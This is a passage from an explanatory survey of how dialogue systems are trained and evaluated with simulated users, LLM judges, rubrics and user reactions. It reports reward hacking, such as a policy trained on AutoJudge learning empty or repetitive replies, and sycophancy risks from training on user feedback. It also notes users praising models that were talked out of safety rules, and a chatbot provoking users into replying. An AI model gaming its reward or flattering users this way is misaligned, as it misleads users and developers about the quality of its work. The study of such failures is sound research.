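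In a direct comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, CollabLLM asked a question in response to 3.2% of requests with an unclear purpose, compared with 76.6% for DialogGRPO. But the test comes from the DialogGRPO paper and was designed to match DialogGRPO's training, while CollabLLM had been trained for documents, code and mathematics.

### Choosing between whole conversations

A developer can avoid scoring individual turns by asking which of two complete conversations is better. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) develops this idea with simulated lessons in which the policy plays the teacher and another model plays the student. A judge who sees the whole lesson can recognise that a question which first confused the student led to better understanding later, while a judge choosing between two replies mid-lesson has to guess what effect each will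 have.

DPO can be adapted to such choices. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer interactions, describes the simplest approach as applying the usual objective to the whole dialogue. The probability of all the policy's replies is the product of their separate probabilities, so their log-ratios add up:

s(conversation) = s(reply 1) + s(reply 2) + s(reply 3) + …

The loss then compares the total for the chosen conversation with the total for the rejected one. As with GRPO, a bad reply in the chosen conversation becomes more likely along with the good ones. Comparing whole conversations gives the judge a better question to answer, but doesn't solve credit assignment.

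The judge in the lesson experiment was also a language model, Flan-T5 XL, with written instructions on what makes a good lesson. It compared 1,600 conversations for each pair of training methods, enough to detect small differences in how well the lessons fit the instructions. The experiment had no real learners, so it did not measure whether the lessons helped anyone learn.

### Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

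Simulated users make these methods practical. In EIBench, training an 8-billion-parameter model took up to 256,000 messages from the simulated user, far more than a research team could reasonably collect from people. But the trained systems are also tested with simulated users, which makes it harder to tell whether they are better for real ones.

| Method | Played the user in tests | Measure of success |
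|---|---|---|
| MICA | A language model | A model's estimate of unmet needs |
| EIBench training | A language model | The simulated user's emotion and relationship |
| FACA | A language model | The final state of the task |
| DialogGRPO | A language model with a list of facts | How well the answer covers the facts |
| Sales agent | A language model | A model's judgement of sales and compliance |
| CollabLLM | Language models and people | Task scores, model judges, and people's satisfaction and time |

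FACA has the most reliable measure of success among the methods that used only simulated users, because a program checks whether the agent completed the task. The others also depend on language models as judges, which have their own biases.

A simulated user behaves as its designers decide. EIBench instructs its user not to accept apologies or solutions too quickly, and a more forgiving instruction would presumably raise every score. DialogGRPO's user always supplies a fact when the assistant asks the right question. Zhang, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that real people may give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to explain, so their results are probably an upper limit.

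In one EIBench scenario, a customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, past the 14-day limit. The untrained model repeated the policy, and the customer's anger ended at 91 out of 100. The trained model asked what had gone wrong, promised to report the missing feature and offered a credit, and the anger ended at 52. The trained model's response sounds like better service, but the simulated customer, unlike a real one, had no account and couldn't check whether the credit had arrived.

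A model's score can depend on which model plays the user. Zhu and colleagues ranked 15 models using two simulators, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Qwen3-Max came third when it played the user itself and eleventh when DeepSeek did. DeepSeek came second with itself as the user and tenth with Qwen3-Max. Without these self-assessments, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 22.4 with the simulator used in its training and 16.6 with the other, still far above its starting score of −23.7. Most of what it learned therefore carried over to the other simulator, but some of it was specific to the training simulator's preferences.

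Zhu and colleagues also compared the simulators with people. In 4,416 comparisons, 42 annotators took on the role of the user, talked to two anonymous models at once and chose the one that handled the situation better. Leaving out self-assessments again, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 with the Qwen3-Max ranking and 0.70 with the DeepSeek one. The agreement was fairly good overall, but there were large exceptions. For example, Google's Gemini-3-Flash came second with people but eighth and tenth with the simulators. People seemed to like how it treated the problem as one to solve together.

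Even this test is limited, because the annotators were acting out somebody else's troubles and Zhu and colleagues had selected them partly for agreeing with experts. The comparisons also covered only the 15 existing models, not the ones trained with turn rewards. A simulator's scores can rank ordinary models reasonably well but be unreliable for a model trained to raise those scores over thousands of conversations, for the same reason that reward models become unreliable when over-optimised.

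For the sales agent, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the simulated customers, which scored 4.897 on average, slightly above the 4.885 of human experts. The higher score may reflect a weakness in the measure as well as the quality of the simulator. A high rating from GPT-4.1 doesn't establish that real customers would buy when simulated ones do.

Among these methods, CollabLLM has the best evidence from people. In a study with 201 participants, it increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. Both results matter because a system that asks more questions could easily have been slower and more annoying. However, the satisfaction result reflects how people felt about the conversation, not whether it helped them later, and saving time is more clearly useful to someone writing a document than to someone talking about a lost friend.

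A similar test of the other methods could be small. People could talk to two copies of the same model, one trained on the final score alone and one trained with credit for each turn, without knowing which was which. If they preferred the second 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons would probably be enough to detect that preference, fewer than half as many as Zhu and colleagues collected for each model in their ranking.

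## Can a model or a written list of criteria stand in for the human judge?

A substitute for the human judge can either measure how good a system's replies are or supply the reward for training. In some tests, language models now measure quality about as well as a second person would, though in others they do much worse. Supplying the reward is harder, because training shifts the system towards any kind of reply that the substitute overrates.

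### Counting shared words

The simplest substitutes compare a reply with a reference reply that a person wrote. BLEU, which came from machine translation, counts how many of the reply's words and short word sequences also appear in the reference. The version called BLEU-2 uses single words and pairs:

BLEU-2 = √(share of words that match × share of pairs that match)

It also penalises replies that are shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "You could phone your friend before writing." The reply "You could sue your friend before writing" matches six of the seven words and four of the six pairs of adjacent words, so it scores √(0.857 × 0.667) = 0.76. "Why not ring for a chat first?" gives almost the same advice as the reference and scores 0.

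*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared such measures with human ratings of replies to Twitter conversations and to technical support chats about Ubuntu, an operating system. METEOR also counts synonyms and paraphrases as matches, and ROUGE is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. The embedding average represents words as lists of numbers, so words with similar uses get similar numbers. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means two sets of scores put the replies in the same order.

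| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the human judges, compared with the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic measures had a statistically significant correlation with human ratings on Ubuntu. The best correlation on Twitter, from BLEU-2, depended partly on common words and punctuation, and fell to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed them. BLEU's single-word score also varied with length. It averaged 0.17 for replies close in length to the reference and 0.10 for the rest, although people rated the two groups almost the same.

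A larger test by Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, gave worse results. They collected human ratings of 4,104 Twitter replies and found that the ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with BLEU-2 and 0.05 with BLEU-4. They point out that word overlap is more informative in translation, where a sentence has fairly few good versions. Word overlap also ignores the conversation, so a reply that suits one question gets the same score after a different question if the reference stays the same.

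### Learning to predict the ratings

Lowe and colleagues used their ratings to train a model called ADEM. It turns the conversation, the reference and the system's reply into lists of 50 numbers each, then calculates

score = (match with the conversation + match with the reference − α) / β

where α and β are constants that keep the first scores between 1 and 5. Training adjusts how ADEM computes the two matches so that its scores come closer to people's. The human judges tended to prefer shorter replies, so Lowe and colleagues balanced the lengths in the training data to stop ADEM from using length as a shortcut.

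ADEM's scores correlated at 0.44 with human ratings on 616 replies to conversations it had not seen, compared with 0.15 for ROUGE. A version that used only the conversation reached 0.36, so a reference reply helped but was not essential. Even a correlation of 0.44 explains only about 19% of the variation in ratings.

ADEM was also easy to fool. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) altered replies to see whether the scores changed sensibly, and found that just reversing the word order could fool it. An ordinary test set would not reveal this weakness, because chatbots rarely produce replies with the words in reverse order.

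### The judge that failed as a reward

AutoJudge is the clearest early example of a useful measure failing in training. Deriu and Cieliebak (2019) describe it in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, and its design builds on ADEM's. AutoJudge needs no reference reply, so it can score a live conversation. To collect training data, they had each of five chatbots talk to itself from 100 opening exchanges, for ten turns each time. This produced 500 dialogues with 5,000 replies, and three crowdworkers rated each reply from 1 to 5.

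The workers often disagreed, and the correlation between two workers' marks was typically 0.40. AutoJudge's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the final ratings, but each final rating combined three people's marks and so was less noisy than any one person's. The higher correlation therefore doesn't show that AutoJudge is a better judge than a person. More impressively, the correlation was still 0.54 for chatbots that were not in AutoJudge's training data.

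Deriu and Cieliebak then used AutoJudge to choose the best of the five chatbots' replies at each turn. People rated the resulting dialogues 3.47 on average, compared with 3.31 for the best single chatbot. With only 100 dialogues per system, some of that gap could be luck, but choosing replies with AutoJudge was at least no worse than relying on one chatbot.

Finally, they used AutoJudge's scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. Over 80 episodes, the total reward rose from 21.74 to 37.41, yet the dialogues became incoherent or useless. The policy had learned to give empty replies, repeat itself, or use one stock reply for everything. AutoJudge often gave such replies high scores because the five original chatbots had produced few examples of them for people to rate.

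The same judge can do one job well and another badly. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a chatbot gives an empty reply once in 1,000 turns, and the judge scores empty replies 5 and ordinary replies about 3. The error would hardly affect the judge's correlation with people's ratings on a few hundred replies. If the judge picked the best of five replies, one of them would be empty only about 0.5% of the time.

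Reinforcement learning, however, can make the rare empty reply common. With the KL-penalised objective used in RLHF and β at 0.2, the best policy multiplies the odds of an empty reply by exp((5 − 3) / 0.2), or about 22,000. About 96% of its replies would then be empty. A correlation measured before training can't predict this over-optimisation.

Deriu and Cieliebak tried to improve AutoJudge by adding artificial bad replies to its training data, but its correlation with human judgments fell to 0.50 and reinforcement learning worked no better. They suspected that there are different types of bad reply, so examples of one type may not teach a judge to recognise another.

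### Asking a language model

An LLM judge doesn't need ratings collected to train it. The developer gives it the conversation, a description of what makes a good reply, and either one reply to score or two to compare. The judge usually writes a short explanation before its verdict. It can also read the whole conversation, and it treats "ringing a friend" and "phoning a friend" as the same thing.

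In the 2023 study that introduced MT-bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of choices, excluding ties, while people agreed with each other on 81%. A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by making fewer random mistakes or by sharing their most common biases.

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters as a judge. It matched human preferences on 82.3% of about 1,200 Chinese-language comparisons, compared with 79.6% for the best ordinary reward model they tested. But they had first used several language models to help mark obvious errors in the human labels, which may have made the remaining labels easier for a language model to predict.

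LLM judges have three well-known biases:

- **Position.** In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time.
- **Length.** Zheng and colleagues padded answers by repeating list items in different words. Two older models preferred the padded answer about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time.
- **Own style.** GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Anthropic's first Claude model gave its own about 25% more. Zheng and colleagues did not have enough data to be sure that this was favouritism.

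The order in which two texts are presented still affects newer judges' preferences. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 compare 596 pairs of video scripts in both orders, and more than 80% of the preferences stayed the same. Some of the reversals were probably close calls. Jia and colleagues accept a preference only if the judge gives it in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. This corrects for position but not for a bias toward longer text, because a padded letter is just as long in either order.

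### Judging a long conversation

In their negotiation exercise, Lu and colleagues had 38 people compare replies from a fine-tuned Llama 3 with a human-written script. They also asked four LLMs to rate the same replies on the same scales. The best of these judges was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.52 with the participants' ratings.

That average combines two very different correlations, 0.63 for the human-written replies and −0.001 for the ones Llama wrote. There were only 23 replies of each kind, so both figures are imprecise, but a judge that can't rank model-written replies is of little use for comparing chatbots. The result doesn't show that Gemini favoured Llama's style, since a judge could overrate every model-written reply and still rank them correctly.

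Showing Gemini six replies with their human ratings raised the overall correlation to 0.66 and greatly improved its ratings of Llama's replies. But the examples came from the same exercise, so the benefit may be smaller in a new setting. Gemini also did fairly well at choosing between replies. Lu and colleagues ran each comparison 50 times, in random order, and the share of runs in which Gemini chose Llama's reply correlated at 0.66 with the share of people who chose it.

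Gemini then judged three more exercises of over 30 turns each. It again preferred the human-written replies, and its ratings of them rose as the conversation went on. Llama's replies tended to fall behind, but the trend just missed statistical significance. People did not judge these exercises, so the results depend on Gemini's judgement carrying over from the first exercise.

LLM judges did much worse in the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC-12), a 2025 competition to predict human ratings of whole conversations on ten qualities, including empathy, trust and curiosity. Elizabeth and colleagues entered four systems, one of which prompted language models to act as judges. On the test set, their systems' average correlations were 0.14 to 0.15. The organisers' judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.17.

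Even these low figures overstate how well the systems agreed with people, because the competition ignored the sign of each correlation. A system whose trust scores tended to fall when people's rose got the same credit as one with an equally strong positive correlation. If all 120 test dialogues had ratings, random scores would average about 0.07 by this measure. With the signs restored, the organisers' judge averages 0.12, the prompted judge 0.06, and a small regression model 0.13, so the winner no longer has a clear lead.

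The human ratings were part of the problem. Only one person had rated each DSTC-12 dialogue, and the rating scales differed between the training and test data. Relevance, for example, was rated 0–100 in the training data and 1–10 in the test data. Elizabeth and colleagues' regression model scored 0.79 for relevance on the development dialogues and −0.10 on the test set. Entrants could also use only models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so the competition provides little evidence of what the strongest judges can do.

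Long conversations pose a specific difficulty, which is choosing how much of the dialogue the judge should read. Elizabeth and colleagues tried giving their judges the whole dialogue, a summary, or only the beginning or end. This choice affected the correlations slightly more than the choice of language model did. To rate how well the chatbot avoided repetition, they chose to show the judge only the first 40% of the dialogue, so it would miss a question that the chatbot asked early on and repeated near the end.

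### Turning a judgement into a list

A rubric replaces the question "How good is this reply?" with a list of smaller ones. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to the marking schemes that teachers use. They distinguish scoring several qualities on a scale from asking a series of yes-or-no questions. With yes-or-no criteria, the usual formula is

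score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, and "meeting" it means committing the fault. Here is how a rubric might apply to one draft of the letter to the estranged friend:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Apologises for the user's part in the quarrel | 5 | Yes |
| Mentions the loan without blaming the friend | 3 | Yes |
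| Suggests a way to get back in touch | 2 | No |
| Invents something that the user never said | −4 | Yes |

The score is (5 + 3 − 4) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.4. If the judge missed the invention, the score would double to 0.8. A draft without an apology that met the other two positive criteria and invented nothing would score higher than this one, at 0.5. The user might disagree with that result, but she could see which weight caused it, which she couldn't do with a single score from a reward model.

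*Improving Alignment of Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements* (2022) describes an early attempt to train a chatbot with written rules. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not pretending to be human, for their chatbot Sparrow. People tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. A model was trained on these judgements to detect violations, and Sparrow's reward combined this model's output with that of a model of people's general preferences. After training, people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. Sparrow also cited evidence for factual answers, and the evidence supported the answer 78% of the time.

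Sparrow's rules applied to every conversation. *HealthBench* (2025), by Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, instead has a separate rubric for each of 5,000 health conversations. A group of 262 doctors wrote 48,562 different criteria, and a language model checks each reply against the criteria for that conversation. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, scored 32% and 60%. A doctor can require a reply to ask about a symptom that the user didn't think to mention, so the score can reflect expertise that most users lack. But the model being tested only adds the next reply to an existing conversation, so HealthBench doesn't measure how well it would handle the rest.

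### Training on rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, used such lists as training signals. A language model writes a rubric for each request, an LLM judge checks the policy's replies against it, and GRPO trains the policy on the scores. Verifiable rewards are a special case of this method in which the rubric's only criterion is whether the answer is correct.

*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the method on three small models as a baseline for its own method. The table shows scores out of 100 on HealthBench and two tests in psychology, before and after training.

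| Model | HealthBench | CPsyCoun | HeartBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.4 → 37.1 | 31.4 → 77.4 | 44.2 → 50.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.9 → 41.9 | 40.1 → 83.7 | 46.3 → 48.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 28.6 → 48.3 | 30.2 → 73.6 | 45.6 → 49.5 |

Every score rose, and the HealthBench gains are large. But after the same training, Qwen3-8B gained 44 points on one of the two psychology tests and only 2 on the other, so a large gain on a single test is weak evidence that a model has become better at talking to people in distress. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it may favour a policy that has learned to cover the kinds of points that rubrics tend to list.

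### Criteria that every reply meets

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. If all eight drafts in a group apologise, the apology criterion adds the same 5 points to each, and those points disappear when GRPO subtracts the group's mean score. Once every draft meets every positive criterion and commits no faults, all the drafts score the same and the policy learns nothing, even if some are much better than others.

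Tian and colleagues' method, RARE, replaces such criteria during training. When all eight replies to a request get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 looks for differences between them that the rest of the rubric doesn't cover and writes a new criterion about one of them. The judge then rescores the eight replies. RARE replaces at most three criteria at a time and keeps any that still separate the replies. It also keeps criteria that every reply fails, because they may describe something the policy has yet to learn.

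In one case, eight ghost story scripts all contained every element the user had requested. The new criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script got full marks because its revelation explained the clues. Another got zero because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to write video scripts and scored the results on twelve fixed measures, from 0 to 100:

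| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| One fixed rubric for each type of video | 72.8 |
| RARE, adding good qualities to look for | 74.0 |
| RARE, adding faults to avoid | 75.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using a rubric at all, and RARE improved on that by up to 3.8 points. Looking for faults probably works better because the new criterion starts from a weakness that some of the current scripts have. Writing a separate fixed rubric for every request did slightly worse than using one per type of video, so a more specific rubric isn't necessarily better.

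GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and did the final scoring, so the policy may have learned to produce what GPT-5.4 scores highly. The small trained model outscored Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far more capable general model, by more than 8 points, which is a warning sign. A human check provides better evidence: five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. The majority preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13, with no clear winner in the other nine.

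Sixty pairs are enough to show an advantage but not to measure it precisely. RARE's gains were also small on other kinds of text. On one writing test, its score rose from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10. The study didn't cover conversation, where a rubric would also have to account for users changing their minds.

New criteria can also become useless once every reply meets them. Tian and colleagues tracked 846 replacement criteria that had initially shown that replies could improve. When the same requests came up again in the second pass through the data, all eight replies got full marks on 24.5% of these criteria. Zhang and colleagues make existing criteria stricter when every reply meets them, and easier when no reply does. On Qwen3-4B, this and some extra training raised the HealthBench score to 41.0, from 37.1 with ordinary rubric training.

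### Scoring one reply or comparing two

A policy can also learn to satisfy the words of a criterion without doing what its author wanted. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply that includes unsupported statistics. Adding a criterion about evidence may not help much, because the reply can lose a few marks there and still score well overall. A separate penalty can remove the advantage of including them, but it may also punish harmless replies too heavily. The paper's system therefore lets a language model change the scoring method as well as the criteria during training. The trained model scored higher than the starting model by 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 in role-play.

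Jia and colleagues object to scoring replies one at a time. An absolute score is meaningful only if the judge applies the same standard to every request and every criterion, which is hard to ensure, and they argue that such scores remain vulnerable to gaming. In the Open Rubric System, the judge first identifies the important differences between two replies and then writes criteria about those differences. For each criterion, it gives a verdict from −2 (the first reply is much worse) to +2 (much better). The result is the weighted average of the verdicts. With weights of 5, 3 and 2 and verdicts of +1, −2 and +2, it is

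(5 × 1 + 3 × (−2) + 2 × 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.3

so the judge slightly prefers the first reply. Facts that a program can check, such as a word limit, remain separate and add to or subtract from the reward.

Comparing every pair in a group of eight replies would take 28 comparisons, so to save time the system picks one reply at random and compares the other seven with it. The judge writes the criteria by following a general set of principles, which the researchers refined by testing them against human preferences.

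Comparisons predicted human preferences better than single scores did. On the Chinese-language set, the same judge was right 82.3% of the time with comparisons and 76.2% with single scores. The advantage was smaller on three other tests, ranging from 0.7 to 4.6 points.

The researchers also trained a policy with each kind of reward. The average score over five tests was 68.4 with an ordinary reward model, 69.4 with single rubric scores and 71.3 with comparisons. Most of the gain came from one test of how well a model judges writing, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. Scores on EQ-Bench, the test of emotional intelligence, fell slightly across the three rewards, from 82.2 to 81.6 to 81.2. These results support using comparisons in general, but they provide no evidence of better emotional conversation.

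They also don't establish that comparisons are harder to game. A policy could still learn to write whatever wins comparisons. If the judge prefers longer letters, the criteria it writes about the differences between two letters may just justify choosing the longer one. A direct test would be to train a policy for much longer under each kind of reward and ask people at several points whether its replies were still improving.

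### What the list leaves out

Some qualities depend on how parts of a reply fit together. Mentioning the loan may be sensible in a letter that apologises and hurtful in one that doesn't, but the formula adds 3 points in both cases. The developer could add a criterion for that combination, and others for letters where the apology comes too late or sounds grudging. The list would soon become long and still miss combinations that nobody had thought of.

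Timing is also a problem for rubrics. If the user is still angry, the best reply may be a short question that meets none of the criteria for a good letter. A rubric could reward that question only if its author knew in advance that the user wasn't ready for a draft. RARE can add criteria once the policy's replies differ in a new way, but it can't reward tact that no reply shows or that the judge misses.

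The developer could also add a broad criterion, such as "The friend would want to answer this letter," which might capture warmth and tact better than ten narrower questions. But to apply it, the judge would have to form much the same overall impression that the rubric was meant to break down, and the developer would need to check the judge's answers against those of people who have received such letters.

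## Can a deployed system learn from its users' reactions?

Users of a public chatbot react to far more of its replies than a developer could pay people to judge. Some press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Many more give implicit feedback through what they do or write next, which can indicate whether they were satisfied. Training on these reactions has improved several models on standard tests. But a reaction reflects only what the user noticed and felt at the time, so this training can also teach a system to flatter people or hide its failures.

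### What users do after a reply

WildChat is a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, from people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages into types. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Most of the rest repeated an earlier request with a correction or more detail. These follow-ups made up 83% of users' messages after the fifth turn.

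It is harder to find out how common thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it doesn't report how often ChatGPT's users press either button. The percentages in this table are shares of all user messages and come from Jin and colleagues.

| Reaction | How common | How it can mislead |
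|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Not reported | The user may be rewarding agreement |
| Correction or added detail | 26.5% | The reply may have been right for an incomplete request |
| Rephrased request | Split between corrections and new requests | The user may have thought of a better question |
| Same request again | 4.8% | The user may want a second version to choose from |
| Thanks or praise | 1.3% | The user may be polite, or unaware of a mistake |
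| Leaving | Once per conversation | The user may be finished or may have given up |
| Long conversation | 2.5 turns on average | The user may be interested or stuck |

These figures are rough because a language model did the sorting. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found much more feedback. It appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback in the same conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o, a stronger model, and different categories, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

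Users rarely praise a model's answers, and some of the praise is for answers the model should not have given. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read the requests, they saw that users tended to praise a model for answering improper requests that it might have refused. In LMSYS, a collection of chats with models on the Chatbot Arena site, many of the praised replies were responses to attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Training a model on praise alone would encourage such replies.

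### Two early attempts

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues built a "self-feeding" chatbot for small talk in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019). After each message from the user, a classifier estimated whether she was satisfied. If she was, the chatbot saved her message as an example of what a person might say at that point. If she wasn't, it apologised and asked what it should have said, and it was later trained to predict her answer.

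Hancock and colleagues tested the chatbot by having it choose from 20 candidate replies the one a person had given. A version trained on 20,000 ordinary examples was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 saved messages and 60,000 answers to the chatbot's question raised this to 39.7%. For a version that started with 131,000 ordinary examples, the added data raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%.

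When Hancock and colleagues also trained the chatbot on 32,000 of its own replies that the classifier had judged satisfactory, its accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. Copying the user avoids this problem, but it makes sense only when both sides are doing the same thing, as in small talk. An assistant can't learn how to advise the woman about her quarrel by copying her account of it. The users were also crowdworkers, who may be more willing than the public to explain what a chatbot should have said.

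In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on 3.1 million BlenderBot replies and the messages from the public that followed. Each classifier predicted a particular reaction, such as a long or joyful answer. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies and sent the one with the best predicted reaction. Crowdworkers compared these replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked them for bad behaviour.

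| Predicted reaction | Wins minus losses, in percentage points | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user answers at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| An answer of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A positive answer of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| A joyful answer of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

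Optimizing the chatbot to get any answer from the user, the simplest way to prolong a conversation, made it more controversial but no more popular. Pang and colleagues suggest that it was provoking users into responding once more. Optimizing for long answers from users produced the most popular chatbot messages, but also more unfriendly ones. They also tried to predict how many messages would follow, but couldn't train a classifier that worked.

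Joy looks like the safest target in the table, but it would be a poor one for a conversation about a lost friend. Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot which avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as injustice. Their experiment also stayed close to the original chatbot, since choosing the best of 20 replies gives a KL divergence of only about 2. Reinforcement learning could push a chatbot much further towards saying whatever provokes an answer.

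### Using the words of a complaint

Users who complain in writing often explain what was wrong with an answer, which gives more information than a thumbs-down. Liu and colleagues tested whether that extra information improves training. They collected requests whose answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers. In one version it was given the old answer and the complaint along with the request, and in another only the request. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 of the new answers.

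The models took two tests, with GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench has short questions written by researchers, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the results for training data from WildChat:

| Answers used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
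| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best results on the short questions but much worse results on the hard requests, where Vicuna scored lower than before training. Data from LMSYS gave a similar pattern, except that the complaints didn't help Mistral on MT-Bench. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since training on that model's answers to random requests greatly raised Mistral's scores.

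One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that this training teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes. Suppose a user asks for a chart, then complains that the vertical axis has no label. The new training example pairs the original request, which didn't mention labels, with a labelled chart. A model that learns to add sensible extras will do well on short, vague requests, but the extras may break the user's instructions when a request spells out what she wants. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

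They also tried KTO, treating answers that drew praise as good and answers that drew complaints as bad. With the WildChat data, Mistral improved on both tests, but Vicuna barely changed on MT-Bench and fell from 26.0 to 24.3 on WildBench.

### A signal for every word

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the complaint without writing a new answer. Their method calculates the probability of each token in the old reply twice. The first calculation uses the conversation up to that point. The second also gives the model the user's next message, with an instruction to use it as a guide. The token's advantage is

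log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

If adding the complaint to the model's input lowers a word's probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the word's advantage is log(0.1 / 0.4) = −1.39, and training makes it less likely. A word that rises from 0.3 to 0.6 has an advantage of log(0.6 / 0.3) = +0.69. This method is called self-distillation because the model with the complaint acts as a teacher for the same model without it.

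In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The assistant answers yes but adds that water is wet, and the user complains. The extra words become less probable when the model is shown the complaint, so training discourages those words specifically. The method can thus assign credit to individual parts of a reply without a rating or a separate judge. When the user's next message is about something else, the reply is nearly as probable with that message as without it, so the model learns very little from it. This is useful because many messages in WildChat are new requests.

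Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations, which contained about 50,000 replies that were followed by another message. The conversations came from WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat that favours conversations with signs of feedback. The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval measures how often a model judge prefers the replies, corrected for length, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. The last two columns come from ArenaHard.

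| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard maths and coding requests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B, trained by imitation | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, also trained with DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

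Qwen3-4B's score on hard requests fell from 9.0 to 7.8, the one clear loss. Most of the gains were small, and the largest was in a test that relies on a model's judgement. When the researchers replaced the selected conversations with a random sample from WildChat, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7, but fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on the hard requests.

The replies in these logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the models were learning from users' reactions to other systems. Imitation alone doesn't explain their improvement, because Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 when it only imitated the logged replies.

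These results look better than Liu and colleagues', but the two studies used different models and tests, so they don't show that self-distillation is the better method. Self-distillation may do less damage because it adjusts the probabilities of words in an existing reply, whereas Liu and colleagues trained models to reproduce whole answers that included unrequested extras. But like the reaction labels in FACA, it can penalise the assistant when the user has only changed her mind.

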